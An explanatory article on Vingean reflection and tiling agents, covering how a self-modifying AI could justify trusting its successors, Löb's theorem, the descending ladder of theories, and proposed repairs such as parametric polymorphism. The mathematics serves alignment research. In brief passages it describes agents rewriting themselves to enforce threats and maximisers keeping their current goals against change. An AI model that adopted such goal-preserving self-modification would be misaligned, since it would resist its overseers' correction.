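# Vingean Reflection and Tiling Agents: Whether a Self-Modifying Reasoner Can Justify Its Own Reasoning

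## What it means for a reasoner to trust its successor

Vingean reflection is reasoning about how well a mind will do without predicting its particular thoughts or actions. That mind is often similar to the reasoner's own or more capable. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who stressed how hard it is for people to predict what a greater intelligence would do. Researchers in artificial intelligence and mathematical logic have done most of the work on it, mainly by studying programs that have a goal and can build their own replacements.

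A program that runs a railway's timetable could keep choosing every departure itself, or it could write a second program with better methods and hand over the controls. Before it hands over, it needs some reason to think the second program will run the trains well. We call the program that approves a design the parent, and the program built from that design the successor.

Rewriting one's own code raises the same problem. If the timetable program edits itself overnight, today's version has to judge in advance the rules that tomorrow's trains will run by, whether the new code goes onto a new machine or overwrites the old. Even leaving its code alone amounts to approving a successor just like itself. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an article from an online encyclopaedia with many entries on AI alignment, also applies the idea to ordinary thinking. A chess program with a model of itself would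 not spend another minute on a move if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, but it cannot know those thoughts in advance.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that the question matters in practice because people may never design a superintelligent system directly. They may instead build a capable system that creates a superintelligence or turns itself into one. The outcome would then depend on how well the earlier system judged the change.

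### Vinge's principle

IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. So an agent that designs a successor smarter than itself must usually approve the design without knowing the successor's exact future actions. Vinge met this difficulty as a writer when he tried a story about a greater-than-human intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

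Deep Blue's programmers did know that the program searched the tree of possible moves and replies, and they knew the standard it used to compare the resulting positions. So they had good grounds to expect it to play to win, and to play well, and they were more confident about the result than about any single move.

That sounds paradoxical, but a thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes it precise. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, such as 5 per cent each if there are twenty legal moves and the observer has no reason to favour any of them. A second player, RandomBlue, draws every move at random from the observer's own probabilities, so on each turn the observer has exactly the same expectations of both players. But when Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer concludes that the move is probably good and expects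 to do worse than before. When RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, the observer concludes that it has blundered. The observer's belief about how the game will end is therefore not based only on its beliefs about each move. This can happen only because the observer lacks the computing power to follow those beliefs through to the end of the game. A reasoner with what philosophers call logical omniscience would already know every consequence of its beliefs and have no such gap, but no real reasoner comes close to that ideal.

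Vinge's principle concerns what a reasoner can do with the resources it has. It does not hold in very simple, closed games, where everyone may already know the best play. One reader of Arbital objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. That is right in principle, but the reader granted that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. A parent also does not know what its successor will see, so it lacks the inputs needed to work through the successor's code by hand. The timetable program, for example, does not have next winter's snowfall. Soares and Fallenstein added that if a parent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already know all of the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter in any way.

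So the parent has to reason about the successor abstractly, which is what Vingean reflection means in practice. Researchers require that the parent's argument mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "every" and "some". In chess, for example, the parent may argue that "whatever move it makes, it will have chosen that move because it rated the resulting position highest", but not that "it will move the knight". The difficulty grows with the successor's freedom. Soares and Fallenstein thought that existing methods of program verification could ensure that a military drone keeps to certain rules of engagement. They thought an artificial general was a different problem altogether, because it has to run a war and may come up with strategies nobody expected.

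### Tiling, reflective stability and reflective consistency

A successor may build a successor of its own, and so on. A property or design *tiles* when an agent that has it approves successors that have it too, so that it repeats like a tile across a floor. One would want the timetable program to pass on caution at signals in this way.

There is less agreement about what approval requires. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work first appeared, describes the older, logical version, in which the parent trusts later agents because it can prove that their conclusions will be true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead defines trust by preference. One stage of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that other stage, given the opportunity and a definite set of possible modifications. A parent could trust a successor in the second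 sense but not the first, since it might have no wish to alter a successor about which it can prove nothing. The paper also warns that a desirable property seldom tiles by itself. For example, caution at signals persists only if the successor also reasons competently about signals, so the argument must show that this competence persists too.

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it can approve the building of another agent of the same design. *Reflective stability* is a stronger requirement. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it will build only successors that resemble it in that respect. Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected payoff (the average payoff, weighted by probability) clears a set threshold. A satisficer will approve another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But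 it is not reflectively stable, because it may also approve a maximiser, an agent that chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff, if it expects the maximiser to clear the threshold. A program whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the world is stable in that goal, since a successor with a different goal would presumably make fewer paperclips. It need not be stable in its methods, and would replace a slow search routine with a fast one.

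Some designs fail even the modest requirement. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, gives the example of a causal decision theorist, an agent that ranks acts only by what they would cause from now on. Demski and colleagues describe why such an agent might want to be different. It would like to deter others from breaking a contract by threatening a response that would also harm itself. Once somebody has broken the contract, carrying out the threat would bring the agent only harm, so it won't do it, and anyone who understands the agent knows this. If it could rewrite itself beforehand, it would build a successor that carries out its threats.

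None of these terms implies that a reasoner is good. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, pointed out that two self-modifying AIs may have rival properties and each choose to keep its own. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would each choose to keep its current goal. At most one of them can have the right goal, and quite possibly neither does.

### Why the research turned to proofs

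Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, raised the problem of self-modification and proof in a 2011 talk. He and Marcello Herreshoff developed it, refined it substantially with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and worked on it further at another in April 2013. The resulting draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), introduced tiling agents and the logical barrier they run into. MIRI's 2014 agenda listed Vingean reflection among four topics in the design of reliable agents, and in January 2015 MIRI released Fallenstein and Soares's report on it, *Vingean Reflection*.

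Economists and AI researchers usually model a rational agent as working out the consequences of each available act and picking the one with the best expected result. If one of the acts is "build this successor", the agent has to work out what the successor would do, and Vinge's principle rules that out. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on proofs, but defended proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The choice makes sense because a proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. Soares and Fallenstein also observed that people often turn to formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software.

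The argument from here on needs a few terms from logic.

A *formal theory* is a precise language together with some starting sentences, the axioms, and rules for deriving more sentences from them. Everything is strict enough for a machine to check. Write n′ for the number that comes after n. A small theory of addition might have just these axioms:

- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′

A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by the rules. For example, we can prove that 2 + 1 = 3 in the small theory. Since 1 is 0′, 2 + 1 is 2 + 0′. The axiom about y′ gives 2 + 0′ = (2 + 0)′, the axiom about 0 gives (2 + 0)′ = 2′, and 2′ is 3.

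*Peano arithmetic* is the standard theory of the whole numbers. It has axioms like those above for addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and n′ has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction lets Peano arithmetic prove that every number is even or odd, which checking numbers one at a time could never establish. The theory can also express claims about computer programs and proofs, because one can encode both as numbers.

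Logicians write □φ, with a *box*, for "there is a proof of φ", where φ stands for any sentence. So 2 + 6 = 8 is a claim about numbers, while □(2 + 6 = 8) is a claim that a proof, which is a list of sentences, exists. When several theories are being discussed, a subscript on the box shows which one the proof is in.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Anyone who added 2 + 6 = 9 to Peano arithmetic as a new axiom would get an inconsistent theory, since Peano arithmetic already proves that 2 + 6 is not 9. (Reflective consistency, despite the name, is a property of agents and a separate matter.)

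A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. A theory can be consistent without being sound. For example, if a memory cell holds 0, a theory whose only axiom is that the cell holds 5 is consistent but unsound. The *soundness schema* expresses confidence in a theory's soundness. It consists of the statement □φ → φ, "if there is a proof of φ, then φ", for each sentence φ of the language. One instance is "if there is a proof that 2 + 6 = 8, then 2 + 6 = 8".

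### Two registers and a thousand-dollar mistake

In a small example, a machine has two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, both starting at 0. The goal is to set them to numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, which means 2 and 6. Success pays $20, doing nothing pays $0, and any other setting costs $1000.

With those stakes, an agent that has probability p of being right can expect to gain 20p − 1000(1 − p) dollars from acting, which is positive only if p is above 1000/1020, or about 98 per cent. A sensible rule for such an agent is to change the registers only when it has a proof that the new setting meets the goal.

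Suppose now that a parent has not solved the equations, and wants to build a successor that will solve them and set the registers under the same rule. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. For every pair of numbers, the successor writes that pair only if it has proved that the pair meets the goal.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So whatever pair the successor writes will meet the goal.

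The parent doesn't need to know that the pair is 2 and 6, just as the programmers didn't need to know Deep Blue's next move. It can establish the claim about the successor's rule by reading the successor's code. It is harder to establish that whatever the successor proves is true, because that claim is the soundness schema for the successor's theory. If the successor proves things in the same theory as the parent, the parent has to establish that its own theory is sound. Soares and Fallenstein described how one would want an agent to be able to reason: my successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound.

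A person would find it natural to trust a successor that reasons the same way they do. But if an agent relies on proof, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, seems to let it trust only successors whose mathematics is weaker than its own. This limit is known as the Löbian obstacle.

The example therefore raises the question, for logic and decision theory, of whether a reasoner can trust, in general and in advance, the conclusions of a mind that reasons as it does. It also raises an older philosophical question of whether such trust, if possible, justifies anything, since any defence of a way of reasoning must either use that way of reasoning or rely on another that also needs a defence.

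## Why a reasoner cannot prove its own proofs reliable

The parent in the register example has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that its successor proved it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the most direct version of this argument, but a limit that logicians had found decades earlier blocks it.

The parent takes an act only if it has proved that the act leads either to the goal or to the *null outcome*, in which nothing changes and nothing is lost (the $0 payoff in the register example). The rule must allow the null outcome because the successor may never find a proof and so do nothing, and the parent should still be able to approve such a successor.

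Suppose that parent and successor both use a theory T, which includes Peano arithmetic. Write M(x, y) for "x + y = 8 and x × y = 12". The parent would like to prove the following in T:

1. For every x and y, if the successor writes x and y, then T proves M(x, y).
2. If the successor writes nothing, the result is the null outcome.
3. For every x and y, if T proves M(x, y), then M(x, y).
4. So for every x and y, if the successor writes x and y, then M(x, y).
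5. So building the successor leads to the goal or to the null outcome.

Line 5 is what the parent's rule requires. The parent can establish lines 1 and 2 by inspecting the code, and lines 4 and 5 follow by elementary logic. That leaves line 3, a piece of the soundness schema. It is a little stronger than the schema for single sentences because it begins with "for every x and y". The parent needs this general form because it doesn't know which pair the successor will write.

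Line 3 covers bad pairs as well as good ones. For example, 3 and 5 add up to 8, but their product is 15. So line 3 implies that if T proves 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12. Since T already proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, line 3 also implies that T never proves 3 × 5 = 12. T would be inconsistent if it proved both, so the parent can prove line 3 only by proving that its own theory is consistent.

### Löb's theorem

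Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. It applies to any theory T that is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if there is a proof of this sentence, then it is true" only for sentences that T already proves. This is surprising, because one would expect T to prove it for some sentences that T neither proves nor disproves, much as people trust the pages they haven't read in a good textbook.

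The argument needs three facts about provability:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. This holds because T is strong enough to check the proof.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). In other words, T can prove that two proofs combine into a third.
- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, but now as something that T itself proves.

Löb's proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. A programmer can write a program that prints its own code, and because numbers can encode sentences, a logician can use much the same trick to construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, or "if L is provable, then φ". With "true" in place of "provable", this would be a well-known paradox, since "if this sentence is true, then pigs fly" seems to show that pigs fly. Löb's proof uses the parts of that argument that still hold for provability.

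Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), because T proves line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by combining proofs.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by combining proofs again.
5. □L → □□L, by the last of the three facts.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, which is the assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because L is equivalent to line 8.
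10. □L, because T proves line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Nothing before line 7 depends on the assumption, so T proves □L → □φ for any sentence φ. The assumption is needed only to get from □L → □φ to a proof of φ.

In the register example, T does prove that if M(2, 6) has a proof then M(2, 6) is true, but only because it already proves M(2, 6) by adding and multiplying. T could prove the same implication for M(3, 5) only if it proved that 3 × 5 = 12. The parent can therefore vouch for a successor's conclusion only when its own theory already proves it, and it can never give the general assurance in line 3 of its argument. The mathematician Nik Weaver noted a limit of this kind for rational agents in 2005.

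Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, follows from Löb's theorem in a few lines. Let φ be 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 is not 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which is the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this sentence, then T proves 0 = 1. So a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

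If a designer added line 3 to the parent's theory as an axiom, the theory would include its own soundness schema. Such a theory can be written down, using the same kind of self-reference that produced L, but it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the parent could prove that 3 and 5 have a product of 12, write them in the registers and lose $1000.

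### How far the obstacle reaches

In the register example, the successor can avoid the obstacle by skipping proofs and multiplying its two numbers before writing them. The parent can prove that a correct multiplication routine gives correct answers without assuming anything about the soundness of T. The obstacle matters when no finite calculation can settle the goal. For example, "no two trains will ever meet on the single track" covers every day from now on, so a successor would have to establish it by a general argument, and the parent would have to trust general arguments.

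The Löbian obstacle leaves an agent unable to approve a near copy of itself, which is about the most obviously acceptable successor there could be. This is a much more serious problem than the fact that some safe designs have no proof of safety. Any rule that demands proof will reject those designs, but an agent could tolerate that if it still had plenty of others to choose from.

The obstacle remains even when the agent doesn't demand certainty about the world. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that is unsure what will happen and only tries to do well on average. It has a default plan, which may be to do nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component can suggest a different action, but must supply a proof that the action's expected payoff is at least as high as the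 default's. The agent checks the proof and keeps to the default if it finds a mistake.

A person who believes that the agent's theory is sound can see that the agent will do at least as well, on average, as its default plan. Ideally, the agent would use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design. But the argument relies on the soundness of the theory, and if the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it cannot prove that ZFC is sound. If its designers add the missing claim as an axiom, Löb's theorem gives a proof that every possible act is at least as good as the successor's default plan, so the check on suggestions would no longer reject anything.

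### The ladder of theories

A parent can still approve a successor if the parent's theory is stronger. The theory T+1 consists of the axioms of T plus the general form of the soundness schema for T. A parent that uses T+1 can complete the five-line argument about a successor that uses T, because line 3 is an axiom of T+1.

A parent that uses T+1 still cannot approve a successor that also uses T+1, because the new axioms cover only proofs in T, and an argument that uses one of them need not be a proof in T. To approve that successor, the parent needs T+2, which adds the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. Each generation therefore uses a weaker theory than its parent.

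Fallenstein and Soares described an agent that starts seven steps above ZFC. After it rewrites itself seven times, it is left with ZFC and cannot use the argument again. A timetable program that started there and had to justify keeping its own code every night would use up its seven steps within a week.

Starting higher doesn't solve the problem, even if the starting point is infinitely high. *Ordinals* extend the counting numbers past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest come ω, ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω+ω. T+ω is the theory that has the axioms of T+n for every finite n. A parent that uses T+ω can approve a successor that uses any of these T+n, but it has to pick one, and if it picks T+1,000,000, the line has only a million steps left.

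The same thing happens however far up the ladder the line begins, because ordinals are *well-ordered*, meaning that every non-empty collection of them has a smallest member. A sequence of ordinals that went down forever would have no smallest member, since each one would be followed by a smaller one. Every descent therefore ends after finitely many steps, although a parent can make that number as large as it likes.

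### What a weaker theory loses

*Goodstein sequences* show that a theory weakened by dropping axioms that express confidence in other axioms can also no longer prove some ordinary facts about numbers.

To make a Goodstein sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents as sums of powers of 2 as well. Replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by a 4 and subtract 1, and carry on like this with larger and larger bases. Here is how it goes from 4:

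- 4 is 2². Replacing each 2 by 3 gives 3³, which is 27, and subtracting 1 leaves 26.
- 26 is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2. Replacing each 3 by 4 gives 42, and subtracting 1 leaves 41.
- 41 is 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1. Replacing each 4 by 5 gives 61, and subtracting 1 leaves 60.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, even when its numbers seem to grow forever. The sequence that starts at 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts at 4 reaches 0 after a number of steps that has more than 120 million digits.

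In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, the claim that the Goodstein sequence from every starting number reaches 0. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used the example to show the difference between Peano arithmetic and PA+1, the next theory up the ladder, though they marked the claim that PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem as unverified. The claim is correct for the ladder described here. A standard recipe turns any starting number n into a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that the sequence from n reaches 0. Peano arithmetic can prove that the recipe always works, so it proves "for every n, there is a proof that the sequence from n reaches 0". PA+1 can prove this too, and it has the axiom that for every n, if there is such a proof, then the sequence from n reaches 0, so it proves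 Goodstein's theorem.

PA+1 needs the "for every n" in that axiom to prove Goodstein's theorem. Some writers use the name PA+1 for a smaller theory, which adds only the sentence that Peano arithmetic is consistent and does not prove the theorem. Consistency is the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. Adding true claims of that form, that no number of a certain kind exists, never lets Peano arithmetic prove that a slower process finishes, and Goodstein sequences take longer to finish than any process that Peano arithmetic can prove will finish. The soundness schema for single sentences falls short for the same reason. A parent that wants to trust a successor whose choices it can't foresee needs the general form anyway, so the stronger version of PA+1 is the relevant one here.

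Suppose a parent using PA+1 builds a successor that uses Peano arithmetic, and both examine a program that takes a number and computes the Goodstein sequence from that number until it reaches 0. The parent can easily prove that the program always stops, but the successor cannot. Nobody needs such a program, but the example matters because the successor was supposed to be the better reasoner.

### Two repairs that fail

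One can try to keep the same theory from generation to generation by changing the standard for action. Let Safe(x) mean that act x leads to the goal or to the null outcome. Then define a looser standard, Fine(x), which holds if Safe(x) is true or T proves Fine(x). The definition is circular, but the construction that produced L makes it legitimate. Every agent in the line now takes act x only if it has proved Fine(x).

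This seems to remove the gap in the parent's argument. The parent knows that its successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is fine, and by definition an action that T proves fine is fine. So the parent doesn't need the soundness schema. One might think that proofs about proofs must eventually lead to a proof that something is safe, and so hope that the looser standard is still good enough.

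The definition guarantees that T proves □Fine(x) → Fine(x) for every act x, whether or not x is safe. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Fine(x) for every act x, including writing 3 and 5 in the registers. The repair removes the obstacle by making every act count as fine, so a fine act need not be safe.

Another repair reverses the ladder. It uses an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which has the axioms of T and the soundness schema for the next theory in the series. No theory includes a soundness schema for itself. A parent that uses T₀ could approve a successor that uses T₁, which could approve one that uses T₂, and so on without end.

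Unfortunately, all these theories are inconsistent. The series looks the same from every point in it: if one takes a proof in T₀ and raises every index by 1, the result is a proof in T₁. T₀ is strong enough to prove this, and the rest follows quickly:

1. If T₀ proves 0 = 1, then T₁ proves 0 = 1, because 0 = 1 contains no index to raise.
2. If T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, by the soundness schema for T₁.
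3. So if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.

T₀ proves all three lines, and line 3 is again the assumption of Löb's theorem. So T₀ proves 0 = 1, and the same argument works for every other theory in the series. T₀ was supposed to imply only that T₁'s proofs are reliable, but it also implies that its own are. One of the theories that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired has an extra condition in its axioms, which keeps T₀ from proving that the indices can always go up.

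### Belief outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, argues that none of this machinery is necessary. An agent that acts on proofs in some logic must already believe the logic is sound, or it would have no reason to act on them. The agent holds this belief about the logic even though the logic can't prove it. According to the post, this removes the obstacle, because the agent will accept a proof in the same logic from anyone, including a successor.

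The post is right that people who use Peano arithmetic generally believe it is sound, and that they don't get this belief from a proof in Peano arithmetic. The problem arises when the agent acts on the belief. If the parent uses T and also approves designs because it believes T is sound, it is in effect reasoning in T+1, which is T plus that belief. A successor that reasons the same way will sometimes act on conclusions that T alone does not prove. The parent's belief that T is sound doesn't cover those conclusions, so the parent has the same problem with T+1 that it had with T.

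The parent could instead build a more limited successor, one that acts only on proofs in T and has a fixed instruction to build only successors with the same two restrictions. The parent's belief in T would then be enough for it to trust the whole line. But the descendants would be obeying an instruction they could not justify themselves, and none of them could ever adopt a better logic. That may be acceptable in a machine with a narrow job, but it gives up the original aim of having each agent judge its successor's design on the merits.

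### What a solution would have to provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff listed four requirements for a satisfactory account of trust between agents:

- *Indefinitely tiling trust*: agents can go on approving successors without limit, and the trust between them doesn't shrink from one generation to the next.
- *Coherent quantified belief*: what an agent believes about all cases fits with what it believes about each case. Peano arithmetic does poorly here, since it proves that each Goodstein sequence reaches 0 and yet does not prove that they all do.
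- *Reflective trust*: an agent can accept that its own way of reasoning is sound.
- *Naturalistic trust*: an agent can extend the same acceptance to reasoning that takes place elsewhere in the world, for instance in a successor or a pocket calculator, once it knows how the thing works.

The descending ladder offers rather little by this measure. Trust runs out along it, and no agent on it can accept its own theory. A parent can trust a machine it comes across in the world only if the machine uses a weaker theory than the parent.

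The draft also traces the obstacle to three principles. Each seems reasonable, and the obstacle appears only when a designer insists on all three. The *Vingean principle* is that a parent should approve a successor without working out its particular actions. The *tiling principle* is that an agent should be able to approve successors much like itself. The *naturalistic principle* is that an agent should treat itself and its successors as parts of the world and reason about them as it would about anything else.

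Without the Vingean principle, the parent can solve the equations itself and find that the successor will write 2 and 6. It then checks that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and approves the design. It doesn't need to establish whether proofs in T are reliable in general, but it has done all the work it wanted the successor to do. Without the tiling principle, a parent that uses T+1 can accept a successor that uses only T.

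It is less obvious what giving up the naturalistic principle would mean, but many standard models of agents do so. One of them is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reasoner. As Fallenstein and Soares explained, AIXI assumes that its future versions will choose the acts with the highest expected payoff. It never has to prove this, so the obstacle doesn't arise. AIXI can make this assumption only because it is outside the world it reasons about. A real machine is a physical object that people can observe or interfere with. It may also come to want a very different design, such as one that runs on many computers at once with no single part in charge. An agent that assumes its future self will choose well has no way to compare that design with its current one.

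## The view that self-trust can be proved in a modified logic

Löb's theorem stops a consistent theory as strong as Peano arithmetic from proving its own soundness schema, but agents might still be able to rely on proof. A designer could change the theory or what the parent has to prove about a successor, and a small change might be enough.

Proof is worth keeping because small chances of error add up over a long line of successors. If each approval had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being a mistake, a line of a thousand successors would have about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. With proof, if the axioms are true, so is every theorem, whether an agent proves it in the first generation or the millionth. So anyone vouching for the whole line's reasoning only has to vouch for the axioms.

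Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft contains two theories that avoid the obstacle, one by Herreshoff and one by Benja Fallenstein. The draft offers them as evidence that a solution may exist, not as designs for a real agent.

### Infinite descent

Herreshoff's theory repairs the reversed ladder of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, which failed because T₀ could prove that the indices in a proof can always go up by 1. The repair adds a condition to the axioms by which each theory trusts the next. Let ψ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. Besides the axioms of Peano arithmetic, Tₙ has this axiom for each φ:

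ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

The subscripted box means "there is a proof in Tₙ₊₁". For any particular n, a machine can check whether n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, no n does, so Tₙ proves ψ(n) by calculation and then has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ unconditionally. A parent that uses T₀ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on indefinitely. But T₀ cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, so it cannot prove that the indices can always go up.

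These theories are consistent as long as ZF is. To see why, suppose that T₀ proves 0 = 1.

1. The proof ends in a falsehood, so it uses a false axiom. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, so the false one is ψ(0) → (□₁φ → φ), for some φ.
2. That axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true, T₁ proves φ, and φ is false.
3. So T₁ also proves a falsehood. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves a falsehood, and this continues for ever.
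4. So ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.

One can carry out all of this reasoning within ZF. If T₀ proved 0 = 1, ZF would prove that it does, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent.

The cost is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let χ be "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF", and let P be "for every n, Tₙ proves χ". We can argue as follows in Peano arithmetic:

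1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves P. Every Tₙ includes Peano arithmetic, so every Tₙ proves P, and in particular proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves χ.
2. If ψ(n) is true, then by the extra axiom of Tₙ, χ follows from the fact that Tₙ₊₁ proves it. If ψ(n) is false, then n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so χ is true anyway.
3. Tₙ can prove both halves of this, so Tₙ proves χ. The same goes for every n, so P is true.

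Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if there is a proof of P, then P". By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. Since Peano arithmetic is sound, P is true, so T₀ does prove χ.

An agent that used T₀ could check any number and find that it did not encode a contradiction in ZF, yet the agent would be certain that some number did. It might start searching for that number and make plans that depend on the search ending.

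The parent is also wrong about its successor, because T₁ proves χ too and so is unsound. But T₁ is consistent, so when it proves that something never happens, and a program can check each case, the theorem is true. Suppose T₁ proves that no two trains will ever meet on the single track, and a program can work out from the timetable where every train will be on a given day. If two trains were going to meet on some day, T₁ would also prove that by running the program, and would then be inconsistent. T₁'s false theorems are about other matters, such as whether a search will eventually end.

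Fallenstein later showed that such a sequence need not contain false theories, in the note *An Infinitely Descending Sequence of Sound Theories Each Proving the Next Consistent*. Replacing the soundness schema in Herreshoff's axioms with the single statement that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent gives a sequence of this kind. The argument for χ then fails, since a consistent theory might prove χ even if χ is false. If ZF is consistent, all the axioms are true. A parent using one of these theories could accept its successor's proof that no two trains will ever meet, because consistency is enough for that, but it could not accept everything the successor proved.

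### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's own approach, parametric polymorphism, uses the same theory in every generation. It adds to Peano arithmetic a new symbol, κ, that stands for some whole number, but no axiom fixes which. The theory, T(κ), has this axiom for each statement φ(κ):

If κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So T(κ) does treat its own proofs as evidence, but a proof of something about κ counts only as evidence about κ − 1.

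The agent's rule for action must also change. Suppose the timetable program rewrites itself every night. On day t, the new rule lets it take an action only if it has proved in T(κ) that the action will cause no collision on or before day t + κ. If it finds no such action, it keeps every train in its station.

Here is how a parent would approve a successor if κ were 2:

- On day 0, the parent has to prove that the trains will be safe up to day 0 + κ, which is day 2.
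- The successor takes over on day 1. From its code, the parent knows that it will act only on a proof that the trains will be safe up to day 1 + κ.
- Since κ is greater than 0, the parent can use the axiom. It replaces κ by κ − 1, which is 1, and concludes that the trains will be safe up to day 1 + 1, which is day 2 again.
- That leaves only day 0, which the parent can check for itself.

The parent doesn't need to know that κ is 2, because 1 + (κ − 1) is κ for any κ above 0. If κ is 0, the parent only has to prove that day 0 is safe, which doesn't depend on the successor. The successor can use the same argument to approve a successor of its own with the same theory and rule.

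This works because the successor acts one day later than the parent. The register example has no days, so the parent can conclude only "if κ > 0, then M(x, y)" from the successor's proof of M(x, y). If the successor acts on that weaker conclusion, the parent gets "if κ > 1, then M(x, y)", and the condition gets stronger with each generation.

T(κ) has a *standard model*, meaning that all its theorems are true of the ordinary whole numbers for some value of κ. In fact they are true for every value, which can be shown by induction. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because they apply only when κ > 0. Now suppose that all the theorems of T(κ) are true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms are true if everything T(κ) proves about κ is true of n, which we have supposed. All the axioms are therefore true when κ is n + 1, and so are all the theorems.

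If the agent has proved that an act is safe up to day t + κ, a person who follows this proof can put 10 or 1,000,000 in place of κ and conclude that the act is safe forever. The agent can't draw this conclusion, because if T(κ) could prove that its theorems are true for every value of κ, it would prove its own soundness schema for sentences that don't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. It can't even prove that κ isn't 0. The agent would therefore approve an endless line of successors, even though it could prove each act safe only up to a date it can't name. The rule also doesn't suit a goal like "finish the track repairs eventually", which leads to what researchers call the procrastination paradox.

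Fallenstein's *Decreasing Mathematical Strength in One Formalization of Parametric Polymorphism* shows that the mathematics available to agents can still get weaker even though they all use the same theory. If we add κ ≥ 1 to T(κ), we can prove that T(κ) is consistent, because if T(κ) proved 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would follow by the axiom. If we add κ ≥ 2 instead, we can prove that T(κ) with κ ≥ 1 is consistent. Otherwise T(κ) would prove that κ is 0, and by the axiom κ − 1 would be 0, which is impossible if κ is at least 2. The descending sequence of theories therefore returns, with κ as the number of steps left. A parent that assumes κ ≥ 2 to get a stronger theory can rely on a successor that assumes κ ≥ 1, but not on one that also assumes κ ≥ 2.

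### A version in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related idea in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. They gave HOL4 a way to go from "there is a proof of φ in HOL" to φ itself.

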